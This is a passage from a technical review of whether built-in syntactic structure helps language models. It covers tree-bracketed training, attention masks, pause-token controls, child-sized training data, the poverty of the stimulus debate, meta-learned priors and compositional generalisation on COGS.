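*A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* tested the masks' ingredients separately. It made four choices in every combination, which gave 16 designs:

- whether each phrase must have exactly two parts
- whether the text marks where phrases open, or only where they close
- whether the main network or a small extra network computes the summaries
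- whether the model hides a phrase's words once it has summarised them

Hiding the words had the most consistent effect, raising perplexity in all eight pairs of designs that differed only in this choice. A plain model had a perplexity of 17.31, lower than all 16 designs, which ranged from 18.11 to 27.21. A model with trees, ordinary attention and no summaries had a perplexity of 19.97, whereas trees with ordinary attention lowered perplexity in the earlier experiment. The brackets in the newer study had no labels such as NP, which might explain the difference, but the networks and training settings also differed.

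Grammar scores mostly improved. The plain model scored 64.1 on the SG tests, and the model trained on trees with ordinary attention scored 73.1. Twelve of the 16 designs scored between 73.4 and 82.4, but the other four scored only between 40.8 and 51.9. All four used the small extra network to summarise phrases with any number of parts, which it was probably too weak to do. An accurate tree can make a model's grammar worse if the network can't process it properly. This study also tested the mechanical trees mentioned earlier, without summaries. Models trained on them scored 54.2 when the trees grouped words from the left and 42.5 when they grouped words from the right.

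The researchers then trained the most promising designs to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles (the XSum task). They scored these with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. The plain model scored 18.82, the four designs that kept the words visible scored 20.29 to 20.81, and the four that hid them scored 16.02 to 18.07. The model that used trees with ordinary attention scored highest, at 20.88. It also did best at continuing everyday dialogues, scoring 11.04 against the plain model's 10.38, although most of the designs with summaries didn't beat the plain model there.

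It isn't clear how much of this came from what the models had learned, because the tree models also received a parse of each article they had to summarise and the plain model did not. Tree models with ordinary attention were also slower, taking 50.9 milliseconds to generate each token, compared with 5.6 for the plain model.

### Other orders, and structure without extra tokens

All these models write a tree in the same order, completing one phrase before starting the next. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Does Traversal Order Matter?*, tried two alternatives that show more of the sentence plan in advance. For the simple example, both give

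(S Cats (VP S) chase mice VP)

This lists the parts of the sentence, "Cats" and a verb phrase, before filling in the verb phrase. Breadth-first order and production-rule order differ when there is more nesting. Breadth-first order finishes each level of the tree before going deeper, so the words of "Cats in boots chase mice" come out as "cats chase mice in boots", with brackets showing where the last two words belong. Production-rule order lists the parts of a phrase and then completes them one at a time, which keeps the words of this sentence in their normal order.

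Production-rule order was best for summarisation. In designs with summaries and visible words, it scored 0.4 to 0.7 ROUGE points higher than the usual order, a small gain compared with the 3.91 points between its best score (22.17) and a plain model's (18.26). The usual order was best on BLiMP, where the top design scored 72.77 and plain text scored 69.43.

Liu and colleagues' results don't support their claim that their tree models are clearly superior to plain text in all evaluations. Eight of the tree models' 27 BLiMP scores are below the plain-text score, and 29 of their 36 perplexities are above the plain-text one. Some of the perplexities may look worse only because the calculation leaves out some trees.

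Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GiLT*, avoided the extra tokens altogether. Their model builds a graph of links between words as it reads, and adds a description of the graph to the attention calculation. The score for word j becomes

(hⱼ + eⱼ)ᵀ Wₖᵀ W_q hᵢ,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of the current word and the earlier one, Wₖ and W_q are learned matrices, and eⱼ encodes how many links word j has, how far it is from the current word and how deep it lies in the graph. These features can change how much attention a word gets but can't rule it out.

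The plain model scored 72.1 on the SG tests. Adding a graph of meaning relations, such as which noun names the doer of an action, raised the score to 79.7 with almost no change in perplexity. The gain didn't come from longer sequences, since their length stayed the same, and probably didn't come from extra weights, since a larger plain model scored only 71.8. It depended heavily on the type of graph, as the model scored only 72.3 with a graph of purely grammatical links. Even the best graph raised the BLiMP score by only 0.6 points.

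### Trees that the model finds for itself

Parsers need hand-annotated trees for training, and most languages have few. Structure-inducing models instead infer trees from raw text. These trees don't count as a linguistic prior, because the designer supplies only the assumption that sentences consist of nested phrases.

Hu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers*, built a model of this kind called GPST. For any stretch of words, it computes a score aₖ for each point k where the stretch could split in two, and a vector for the phrase that would result. It then averages these vectors with weights exp(aₖ) / Σₘ exp(aₘ). To get a tree, it splits the whole sentence at the highest-scoring point, then splits each part the same way until only single words remain.

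The splits improve because the model is trained to predict each word from the words on both sides of it, and better phrases improve its predictions. A second network then learns to generate the sentence from left to right, with a step that joins two phrases wherever the tree requires one. Hu and colleagues found that if this second network could also influence the splits, the trees increasingly grouped words mechanically from the left, so they blocked that part of the training signal.

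They trained GPST on 9 billion tokens and reported that on almost all tasks it did better than a GPT-2 model of similar size trained on the same text. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025) reported less favourable results in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, where they trained GPST and two other structure-inducing models on about 100 million tokens of English. On BLiMP, an ordinary transformer scored 76.3, GPST 72.4 and the other two models 73.5 and 69.8. The comparison with GPST is imperfect because the ordinary transformer could read the words on both sides of a gap.

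The trees were unstable. Arps and colleagues trained GPST three times on the same text, changing only the random seed, and the trees' similarity to mechanical left-to-right grouping was 16%, 30% and 40%. If the model had learned the grammar of English, its trees should have been much the same each time. GPST did best on artificial bracket languages, where every sequence has only one structure. None of these experiments replaced the induced trees with a parser's while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how much the expert description would have added.

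### Trees against pauses

The mechanical trees in these studies show that the structure has to be right, but they are not a neutral control, because a wrong structure can itself do harm. Pause tokens, the meaningless symbols described earlier, avoid this problem. *Think before you speak* (2023) inserted them at random points in the training text and didn't train the model to predict them.

In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) put one or two pause tokens after every text token, and their model learned to predict them. Brackets made their text about 2.4 times as long, or 3.2 times with every closing bracket doubled. One pause per token doubles the length and two triple it, so the fairest comparison is between doubled brackets and two pauses.

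The study covers 12 configurations, one with plain text and 11 with different brackets and types of attention. One shuffles the brackets but keeps the words in order, as in "(S VP) Cats (VP chase S) mice". The table shows the main results for models with 100 million parameters trained on BBC news.

| Model | BLiMP | SG | XSum (ROUGE) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 70.77 | 69.80 | 22.02 | 15.37 |
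| Trees | 80.95 | 81.40 | 22.84 | 14.74 |
| Trees, doubled closing brackets | 81.46 | 79.47 | 23.03 | 14.71 |
| Trees, Transformer Grammar masks | 83.28 | 79.19 | 20.15 | 16.41 |
| Shuffled brackets | 67.77 | 76.56 | 21.56 | 17.85 |
| One pause per token | 70.85 | 75.11 | 22.38 | 14.92 |
| Two pauses per token | 72.59 | 76.97 | 22.25 | 15.12 |

On BLiMP, the model trained with trees scored about ten points higher than the one trained on plain text, while adding two pauses gained less than two points and shuffling the brackets lost three. This is strong evidence that the structure itself was useful, though it would be stronger if every model had been scored the same way. Wang and colleagues scored tree models by summing over 300 trees from a parser, but tested the shuffled model on plain text without brackets, so the unfamiliar format may explain some of its low score.

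The SG results are less clear. Trees raised the score by 11.6 points over plain text, but two pauses raised it by 7.2 and shuffled brackets by 6.8. More than half of the trees' benefit might therefore come from the extra tokens. In these tests, the tree models had to find their own trees without a parser's suggestions.

The BLiMP gain was just as large with 500 million parameters, where plain text scored 72.31, trees 82.76 and two pauses 72.69. But whether trees improve a model's grammar can depend on the test. On the SG tests, ordinary trees scored only 2.6 points above plain text, and trees with doubled brackets scored 0.2 below it. In an older set of 500-million-parameter runs, on BBC text with many repeated articles, trees lowered the SG score from 71.1 to 63.1 while raising BLiMP by 11 points.

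Many of the smaller differences in these results may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning for summarisation with five random seeds but report only one pretraining run for each configuration. In the earlier bracket-training experiment, BLiMP scores varied by 1.6 points between seeds, which is more than the difference between several of the tree designs.

### Why ordinary attention was enough

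Transformer Grammars use attention masks meant to make the model use the tree, but ordinary attention did as well or better on most measures. With 100 million parameters, the masked model scored higher on BLiMP than the unmasked model trained on ordinary trees, but did worse on the SG tests, summarisation and perplexity. With 500 million, it scored 83.32 on BLiMP, against 82.76 for the unmasked model trained on ordinary trees and 83.72 for the one trained on trees with doubled brackets. The masked model was still almost three ROUGE points behind on summarisation.

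One reason is that ordinary attention can imitate the mask. If ignoring the words of a finished phrase helps, the network can learn to give them weights near zero. It can also learn to store a summary of the phrase at the closing bracket, the first position where the whole phrase is available. Unlike the masked model, it can still attend to an exact word in the phrase when that word is useful.

The pattern of the losses fits this explanation. The masks did most harm in summarising news articles, where the summary often has to repeat names from the article. BLiMP consists of short, separate sentences, so there is no earlier sentence to copy from. When Wang and colleagues kept the phrase summaries but left the words of finished phrases visible, perplexity at 100 million parameters fell from 16.41 to 14.66, and the ROUGE score rose from 20.15 to 21.91. Their model that used the masks in only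 half of its attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) had the lowest perplexity of all, at both sizes. The masks therefore seem to carry some useful information, as long as the model can still attend to the words they hide.

The brackets may also help simply because the model has to predict them. Learning where phrases end gives it extra practice in grammar, whatever type of attention it uses. Or the brackets may help by adding computation where it is most useful, at the ends of phrases, whereas pauses spread it evenly. Wang and colleagues suggest all of these explanations but didn't test them. Replacing each bracket with a pause in the same place would test the last one. If the gain disappeared, extra computation at phrase ends would not be enough to produce it, and the labels and the matching of brackets would matter.

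Ordinary attention is also more practical, because fast standard software for transformers doesn't support these masks. In an early version of the experiment, the masked models trained at about 60% of the speed of models with ordinary attention.

### One billion parameters

For the largest experiment, Wang and colleagues trained five one-billion-parameter models without the masks on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The models took the grammar tests and also answered multiple-choice questions from 11 collections covering school science, common sense and reading comprehension.

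| Model | Average over 11 tasks | BLiMP | SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 53.20 | 79.65 | 88.01 |
| Trees | 53.56 | 81.79 | 89.95 |
| Trees, doubled closing brackets | 55.88 | 80.98 | 89.00 |
| One pause per token | 55.17 | 80.83 | 86.54 |
| Two pauses per token | 55.80 | 80.36 | 86.59 |

The best tree model beat plain text by 2.68 points on the 11 tasks, but it beat the model that had two pauses by only 0.08, so the gain over plain text is not good evidence that syntax helped. The tree model was significantly better on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the pause model was significantly better at choosing a sensible continuation of a text. On the other nine tasks, the differences were too small to tell apart from chance. Without the yes-or-no questions, the pause model has the higher average.

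Doubling the closing brackets raised the average by 2.3 points, while the single brackets had raised it by only 0.4, even though a second copy of "VP)" adds nothing about the sentence's structure. This also suggests that, for general tasks at this size, most of the benefit comes from having more tokens to compute with. The pause model needs no parser, whereas the tree models received a parse of every question and answer.

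Trees still gave a small advantage in grammar. Ordinary trees raised the BLiMP score by 2.1 points over plain text, but adding one pause per token raised it by 1.2. On the SG tests, trees raised the score by one or two points while pauses lowered it, so extra tokens can't explain that gain.

The BLiMP advantage was about ten points in the smaller models, and model size alone probably does not explain why it was lower in the largest ones. The advantage stayed at ten points when the model became five times as large and was trained on less text. The crossover formula gives a reason to expect trees to become less useful, but it depends on the amount of data, and the experiment changed the training text along with model size. The smallest models were trained on about 10 billion tokens of BBC text, with many repeats, and the middle ones on 0.8 billion tokens without repeats. The largest were trained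 on 100 billion tokens of a different kind of text.

The trees may also have become less accurate, because the parser was trained on news and so was better suited to BBC articles than to educational web pages. Nobody measured how many more mistakes it made on the web pages. Less accurate trees should help less at any scale. Separating these causes would require training the large model on different amounts of the same text and checking a sample of the trees by hand.

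The experiment also covers only English, which has good parsers and plenty of plain text. If the theory is right, trees should help more in a language with little text, but such a language often has no good parser. The pause models also don't show what the extra computation could achieve if it were used in the best way. Reading two or three tokens for every token of text takes at least two or three times as much computation, and a plain model could use that computation to read more text or have more weights. Wang and colleagues didn't train such a model, so even the remaining advantage in grammar might disappear in a comparison with equal computation.

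## Grammatical biases in models trained on child-sized amounts of text

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "can" or "does", to the front. In an example from Warstadt (2023), "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" A learner could produce this question by moving either the first auxiliary or the main auxiliary, the one that goes with the main verb. The statement has only one auxiliary, so both rules give the same question.

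The two rules give different questions for "The zebra that can swim does chuckle". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the zebra that swim does chuckle?", which no English speaker would say. Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does the zebra that can swim chuckle?" The first rule is linear because it depends only on word order, while the second is hierarchical because it depends on treating "the zebra that can swim" as a single phrase.

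### The poverty of the stimulus

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that less than 0.1% of the speech addressed to children consists of sentences that distinguish the two rules. Children still learn the hierarchical rule. In a 1987 experiment, children aged about three to four and a half formed such questions correctly 38% of the time, and older children, up to nearly six, 80% of the time.

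What children hear fits several rules, yet they reliably settle on the same one, so they must have a bias towards it. The linguist Noam Chomsky and others go further and argue that this bias must be innate and specific to language. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

The first half of the argument is hard to dispute, since every learner needs some bias to go beyond its examples. The disagreement is over whether that bias must be specific to language. English has plenty of indirect evidence that "the zebra that can swim" is one phrase. For instance, "it" can replace the phrase, and the whole phrase can follow "I saw". A general learner that looked for reusable units might discover the phrase this way, and could then learn the hierarchical rule as easily as the linear one.

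If a network without built-in grammar learned the hierarchical rule from as much language as a child hears, innate grammar would not be necessary for learning it, though children might still have some. A failure would be weaker evidence, because another network without built-in grammar might succeed. The amount of language matters a lot. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz point out that people need several orders of magnitude less data than language models, in reply to the claim that these models have refuted Chomsky's approach.

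### Trees, and ways to do without them

Early experiments supported building in structure. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both a hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The test used statements for which the two rules produce different questions. Networks that processed each sentence along its correct parse tree followed the hierarchical rule, while networks that read the words in sequence did not do so reliably.

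However, the tree-structured networks had a big advantage because their trees already marked "the zebra that can swim" as one phrase. The networks only had to learn what to do with phrases, not how to find them. The experiment showed that trees can lead a network to the hierarchical rule, but it couldn't show that trees are necessary.

Later researchers got the same preference from ordinary networks, as Yang and colleagues describe in their review. Murty and colleagues (2023) did this by training transformers for much longer. In the effect they call "grokking", a network starts to generalise correctly long after it has fitted its training examples. Anyone who stopped training at the usual point would have concluded that the network lacked the right bias.

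Ahuja and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective from outputting only the question that matches a given statement to predicting each word in turn, as a language model does. This may help because predicting the statement's words also rewards knowledge of its structure, such as which noun a verb agrees with. Qin and colleagues (2025) changed the data instead, and found that syntactically richer sentences encouraged the hierarchical rule. But they call this generalisation "unstable" in their title, which recalls how widely the 100 copies of BERT differed on pairs with subject and object swapped.

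These results mean that a network can acquire a hierarchical bias without a linguistic prior. They are weaker evidence about children, because most of these results come from artificial sentences. When Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained networks on transcripts of real speech to children, the networks did not learn the hierarchical rule.

### Training on a child's budget

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that children hear two to seven million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by age 13. BERT, a small model by current standards, learned from more than three billion. The BabyLM Challenge, first held in 2023, is a competition to train the best model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Its organisers supplied a mixture of transcribed speech, subtitles, children's books and encyclopaedia articles.

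The best entries in the first year beat Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words, on the challenge's tests. They used a transformer that combined several recent technical improvements and had no built-in grammar. Many other teams tried to imitate how children learn by presenting easy text before hard text, mostly without success. General engineering therefore helped more at this scale than ordering text by difficulty.

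It is less clear how much we can infer about children from this. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) object in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* that researchers don't agree on what a realistic training text would contain. Only about 10% of the training text for the second challenge's winning entry was speech to children, and the third year's winner in the 10-million-word category used none. Models are also usually trained on the same text several times. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times has processed a billion, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers reply that people can revisit what they heard in memory, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for treating this as equivalent to repeated training.

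They also question tests built from sentence pairs, such as BLiMP. People can judge a sentence without seeing a nearly identical one beside it. A model may also prefer one of the two for reasons unrelated to grammar, which is a problem for some of the constructions below.

### Four constructions

Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench to test several classic poverty-of-the-stimulus cases under the same conditions. It contains 4,500 sentence pairs covering four constructions.

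| Construction | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| *Wanna* | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

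Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word can't move out of, such as "after seeing Jack". Binding concerns reflexives such as "herself", which must refer to a suitable noun in their own clause. The last construction is a restriction on shortening "want to" to "wanna". Speakers don't shorten it in "Who do you want to laugh?", because "who" is the subject of "laugh".

The researchers trained networks on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Estimates of how many words a child has heard by age five range from about 6 to 60 million. About three quarters of the text at the three smaller sizes was transcribed speech, including speech to children and film subtitles. For these sizes, they also made a version without direct evidence, the sentences that separate the right rule from the wrong one for question formation and binding.

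A model gets a pair right if it assigns lower perplexity to the acceptable sentence, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives transformers' average scores over three random seeds. Their training text was filtered to remove direct evidence, except at 100 million words, where it was unfiltered. For comparison, the table includes GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of mostly written text, and a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four.

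| | 5-gram, 10M words | 10M | 30M | 50M | 100M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 58.3% | 68.2% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Question formation | 60.7% | 55.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| Binding | 45.3% | 52.8% | 57.6% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| *Wanna* | 77.4% | 77.7% | 70.1% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 43.6% |

The transformers scored above chance on all four constructions after training on only 10 million words without direct evidence. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can extract hierarchical patterns from indirect evidence alone. The 5-gram model casts doubt on this for two of the constructions. It can't connect an auxiliary at the start of a question with a verb six or seven words later, yet it beat the transformer trained on 10 million words on question formation and equalled it on *wanna*. Patterns among neighbouring words must be enough to score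 above chance on these pairs.

The *wanna* pairs are particularly hard to interpret. The two sentences start with different question words, so a model might prefer one because of how common those words are. When the researchers restored the direct evidence for the other constructions to the 50-million-word text, the 5-gram model's score on *wanna* fell from 74.6% to 5.8%. A 5-gram model has no grammatical rules, so this change can't reflect knowledge of one. GPT-2's score of 43.6% probably doesn't reflect poor grammar either, because *wanna* is rare in writing.

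Child-sized training achieved least on question formation, the most famous example in the debate. The transformers' score drifted down towards chance as the amount of text grew, even though the 100-million-word version contained direct evidence. With that much text, they scored 57.7% when the clause inside the subject was like "who did read the book" and 47.9% when it was like "who the boy did see".

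Scores on binding improved steadily, but the average of 73.1% combines two very different results. The models scored 91.1% on pairs like the one about the boy and the girl, where matching the reflexive to the nearest noun is enough. They scored 55.1% on a second group, where the matching noun may be further away, as in "The girl said that the man who saw the woman likes himself". Matching the nearest noun gives the right answer for only half of the sentence templates in this group, so the scores are about what a purely linear rule would produce. GPT-2 shows the same pattern, with 95.6% and 59.4%.

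The best evidence for the transformers is their performance on islands. They scored well above the 5-gram model and improved with more text, although one type of island remained much harder than the others.

Removing the direct evidence made little difference. With 50 million words, the transformers scored 53.8% on question formation without it and 54.1% with it. About 0.2% of the 6.6 million sentences in the unfiltered text were direct evidence, which gave the models up to about 14,000 examples that separate the two rules. Both scores are close to chance, so it is more likely that the models failed to learn from either direct or indirect evidence than that indirect evidence was enough. If so, the rarity of direct evidence only partly explains their failure.

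The kind of text mattered more. Models trained on Wikipedia scored between 58.7% and 61.0% on question formation, and those trained on the unfiltered child-like text scored between 51.9% and 55.0%. Yang and colleagues' discussion mistakenly states the reverse. Wikipedia sentences averaged 23 words and child-like sentences averaged seven or eight, so the Wikipedia text probably contained more clauses inside other clauses. This would fit Qin and colleagues' finding about syntactically richer data.

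Children reach 89.4% on binding by about age six and a half, and 92.5% on one type of island by age five. These figures come from tasks in which children acted out or produced sentences, so they aren't directly comparable with the models' scores. But the children improved much faster between ages three and six than the models did when their training text grew from 10 to 50 million words.

### Three added biases

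Yang and colleagues then tested whether built-in biases would make the models learn more like children. They tried three, all in a small transformer trained on 10 million words.

The first was pre-pretraining on a Shuffle-Dyck language, in which brackets can cross. The second used dependency parse trees to guide the model's attention during training, without adding any brackets to the text. Dependency trees link each word to the word it depends on instead of grouping words into phrases. In "The zebra that can swim does chuckle", the verb "chuckle" comes five words after "zebra" but is linked directly to it. The training encourages the model to attend more to words that are close in the tree, so the tree acts as a soft prior.

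The third bias favours nearby words and uses no grammar. According to one theory, young children learn language well partly because their limited memory makes them concentrate on short stretches of speech. To imitate this, the model subtracts a penalty of rᵗ × d from the attention score of a word d positions back, where t counts the passes through the training text and r was set to 0.6. At t = 1, the penalty for a word ten positions back is 6, which divides its weight by about 400 before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. At t = 10, the penalty is 0.06, which reduces the weight by about 6%.

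On BLiMP and two other broad tests of grammar, the tree-guided model did best, followed by the models with the recency bias. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were much smaller and less consistent, and no single bias helped with everything. The trees helped with question formation and binding but not with islands, where combining bracket training with the recency bias did help.

This is a disappointing result for linguistic priors, which in theory should help most when relevant examples are rare. But a prior can help with a construction only if it contains information about that construction. A dependency tree shows which words belong together, and this helps identify the main auxiliary or the noun that a reflexive refers to. It doesn't include the rule that a question word can't be moved out of a phrase like "after seeing Jack".

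The comparison also has weaknesses. Yang and colleagues didn't test scrambled trees, so the gains may not all come from the content of the trees. The tree-guided model trained on single sentences, the bracket-trained model trained on longer chunks, and the recency model could look back over at most 32 tokens. The trees came from a parser trained on annotated text, which no child has. The three biases might also have had different effects with a larger model or more text.

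### Teaching a prior through invented languages

All of these methods push a network towards certain sentences or connections. A more ambitious approach specifies a complete preference among possible grammars and then transfers it to a network. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) call this inductive bias distillation in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*.

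Their starting point was a program by Yang and Piantadosi (2022) that learns formal languages, sets of strings defined by an exact rule. Suppose it has seen the strings *a*, *aa* and *aaa*. They could come from a language that allows any number of *a*'s, or from one that allows only one, two or three. The program is Bayesian, which means that it weighs how well each rule h explains the data against how probable h was beforehand. It looks for the rule with the lowest value of

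−log P(data | h) − log P(h).

The program gives simpler rules a higher prior probability P(h), so it favours "any number of *a*'s". It can learn many such languages from ten or fewer examples, but searching through possible rules takes too long for a language as complicated as English.

McCoy and Griffiths defined a similar prior over languages built from a small set of operations. One operation puts parts in sequence, and another chooses between them. A third repeats a part any number of times, as English can repeat prepositional phrases in "under the vase on the table in the library". Another operation, called synchrony, makes separate parts of a string match. The prior gives higher probability to languages that need fewer operations.

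They then drew languages at random from this prior and used them for meta-learning, a kind of training that makes a network better at learning. In each round, a copy of the network learns one language from a few strings and takes a test on others. The method then changes the starting weights θ so that the copy would have done better on the test. If the copy takes a single learning step, the two stages are

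θ′ = θ − α∇L_train(θ), then θ ← θ − β∇L_test(θ′).

Here L is the prediction error, ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest as the starting weights change, and α and β set the step sizes. The method is meant to find starting weights from which the network can quickly learn any one of the languages, whereas ordinary training on many languages would find weights that predict all of them fairly well.

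After 25,000 rounds, they tested the network on the 56 formal languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used. It learned them from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian program did, while the same network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. It took at most five minutes per language, compared with up to seven days for the Bayesian program. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a memory. The method worked less well with transformers.

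The effect was much smaller on English. McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on 8.6 million words that parents spoke to their children. Its perplexity was 19.66, compared with 19.75 for the network with random starting weights. The difference was consistent over 40 runs, but it hardly changes how fast a network can learn English.

As the theory suggests, some of the larger gains came with less text. In the preprint, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) reported that a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text had a perplexity of 51.2 with the distilled prior and 57.4 without it. But the benefit was greatest for small networks with little text and for large networks with a lot, so it didn't simply shrink as the text grew. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a large network needs a certain amount of English before it can adapt what it learned from formal languages with at most ten symbols.

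The network also scored slightly higher on four tests of English grammar. In two of them, most of the improvement came from sentences with repeated structure, such as "The book on the chair in the room is blue", which the network should prefer to "The book was on the chair in the room is blue". Excluding these sentences, the scores were 73.1% with the prior and 73.3% without it on one test, and 71.8% and 71.3% on the other. We would expect this if the prior helps only with the kinds of structure it contains.

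McCoy and Griffiths tested this by removing one operation from the prior at a time. On formal languages, the network got worse at exactly the languages that needed the missing operation. On English, removing repetition made the network worse on sentences with repeated structure, as expected, but so did removing synchrony. They had also expected synchrony to make the network more likely to predict a sentence it had just seen, but the network showed this tendency just as strongly without synchrony in the prior. They conclude that the method reliably transfers the intended bias within the range of languages used for meta-learning, but has less predictable effects outside it.

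### A prior or a good place to start

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, argue that the meta-trained network has not acquired a Bayesian prior. A Bayesian learner takes the prior probability of each hypothesis, P(h), into account throughout learning. Meta-learning changes the network's starting point, but when the network learns a new language it still minimises only the prediction error, which corresponds to the likelihood term in the Bayesian formula.

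This is partly a dispute about terminology, since favourable starting weights are an inductive bias too. But the distinction matters in practice, because a learner with a prior in its objective should keep preferring simple rules however long it trains, while a network that only starts with favourable weights can lose that preference.

McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes with 10 or 100 examples, the network kept improving at predicting its training strings but got worse at predicting new ones. The effect was clearest in languages with a large variety of strings. In languages with few possible strings, most of the test strings had already appeared in training, which hid the problem.

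They also object to how McCoy and Griffiths measured success. The original score considers only the 25 most probable strings. In one of the test languages, each string is n *a*'s followed by n *b*'s, and the probability of each n is (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ⁻¹. The 25 shortest strings therefore account for 99.996% of the probability, and a network can get a perfect score without learning to count beyond 25.

After 1,000 examples, the meta-trained network had a perfect score on this language. But it stopped at the right place only up to n = 38, and too early on longer strings. With 100,000 examples it reached only n = 45. An LSTM can in principle count correctly. The Bayesian program found the exact rule, which works for any n.

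Despite this failure, the network trained on 1,000 examples generalised to strings more than twice as long as any it had seen, none of which had n above 16. With ten examples, none longer than n = 4, it could stop correctly at n as high as 51. Well and colleagues don't report how far a network with random starting weights would get, so their results show that meta-learning falls short of Bayesian learning but don't rule out that it helps.

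The comment *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* disputes the English results and argues that the simulations do not support the claim of rapid learning. This objection is hard to dismiss because the difference in perplexity on the full text is tiny. The original paper had already conceded part of the criticism by describing the effects on English as less predictable.

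Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, suggest that meta-training helps a network learn faster by giving it reusable mechanisms, such as a way to count, rather than a preference for simple grammars. To test this, they created 5,000 formal languages and meta-trained some LSTMs mostly on the simple ones and others mostly on the complex ones. If meta-training had taught the networks to expect languages like the ones they had seen, the second group should have preferred complex rules and done worse. Instead, both groups did about equally well, and much better than networks without meta-training.

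Goodale and colleagues then meta-trained networks on a single language, shuffling its symbols each time so that the networks couldn't memorise them. This could help as much as meta-training on all 5,000 languages, provided that the single language required a useful mechanism. The result is surprising if meta-training is thought of as giving the network a prior, because a prior that puts all the probability on one language should be disastrous for learning any other. One of the helpful languages consists of strings of *a*'s, then *b*'s, then *c*'s, in equal numbers, which a network can produce only by counting. Languages that required no counting or similar memory gave little or no benefit.

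Goodale and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GRUs, a similar kind of network that can't build the same sort of counter. Meta-training gave these networks no advantage, as expected if the LSTMs' advantage comes from a counter. They didn't look inside the LSTMs for one, so the evidence for it is indirect.

The mechanism account can also explain the result when McCoy and Griffiths removed operations from their prior. If a network is never trained on a language with repetition, nothing in its training leads it to develop a mechanism for repetition, so it would be slow to learn languages that need one. The experiment showed that the content of the invented languages matters, but it can't show whether the network learned how probable each kind of language is or only how to process it.

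The two accounts imply different choices of invented languages for meta-training. If networks absorb the prior itself, the languages should resemble human grammar as closely as possible, in the right proportions. If networks acquire mechanisms, one well-chosen language might be enough, even if no human language looks like it. To decide between the accounts, researchers could meta-train one network on languages with human-like grammar and another on a counting language, then train both on the same few million words of English. Goodale and colleagues tested only formal languages, and McCoy and Griffiths had no single-language control.

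## Built-in syntax for understanding sentences with new structures

The grammar tests described so far check whether a model finds a good sentence more probable than a bad one. Semantic parsing tests what a model takes a sentence to mean, by having it translate the sentence into a formal statement. In COGS, "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

Here x₁ is a cat, and x₂ is an event of smiling whose agent, or doer, is x₁. The numbers are the positions of the words, counting from zero.

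A longer sentence shows two ways in which a test can go beyond the training data. If we ignore a mark for "the", "Ava saw a ball in a bowl on the table" becomes

see.agent(x₁, Ava) AND see.theme(x₁, x₃) AND ball(x₃) AND ball.nmod.in(x₃, x₆) AND bowl(x₆) AND bowl.nmod.on(x₆, x₉) AND table(x₉)

The theme is the thing seen, and "nmod" marks a phrase that modifies a noun. If "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in training and a test sentence has it in place of "ball", the formula keeps its structure, and the model only has to write "hedgehog" instead of "ball". But if the test sentence adds "on the floor" at the end, the formula needs a new variable, x₁₂, and a new link, table.nmod.on(x₉, x₁₂). No formula in the training data nests phrases that deeply.

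### New uses of words and new structures

In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) trained Transformers and LSTMs on 24,155 examples, without pretraining. On new sentences of familiar kinds, the networks got 96% to 99% right. On the 21 unfamiliar kinds, Transformers averaged 35%, and two versions of the LSTM averaged 32% and 16%. Among these, scores on new structures were at or near zero, so almost all the correct answers were for new uses of words. A Transformer with five times as many weights did no better. In 90% of the errors on deeply nested sentences, the network's output ended too early.

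Part of the failure came from how the networks were set up. In 2021, Csordás and colleagues raised a Transformer's score to 81% by changing details such as how the word vectors were scaled and when training stopped. But new uses of words make up 86% of the test, so a model can score up to 86% without getting any new structures right. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022) broke the scores down and found that the improved Transformer still scored zero on all three kinds of new structure.

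### Composing a meaning along a tree

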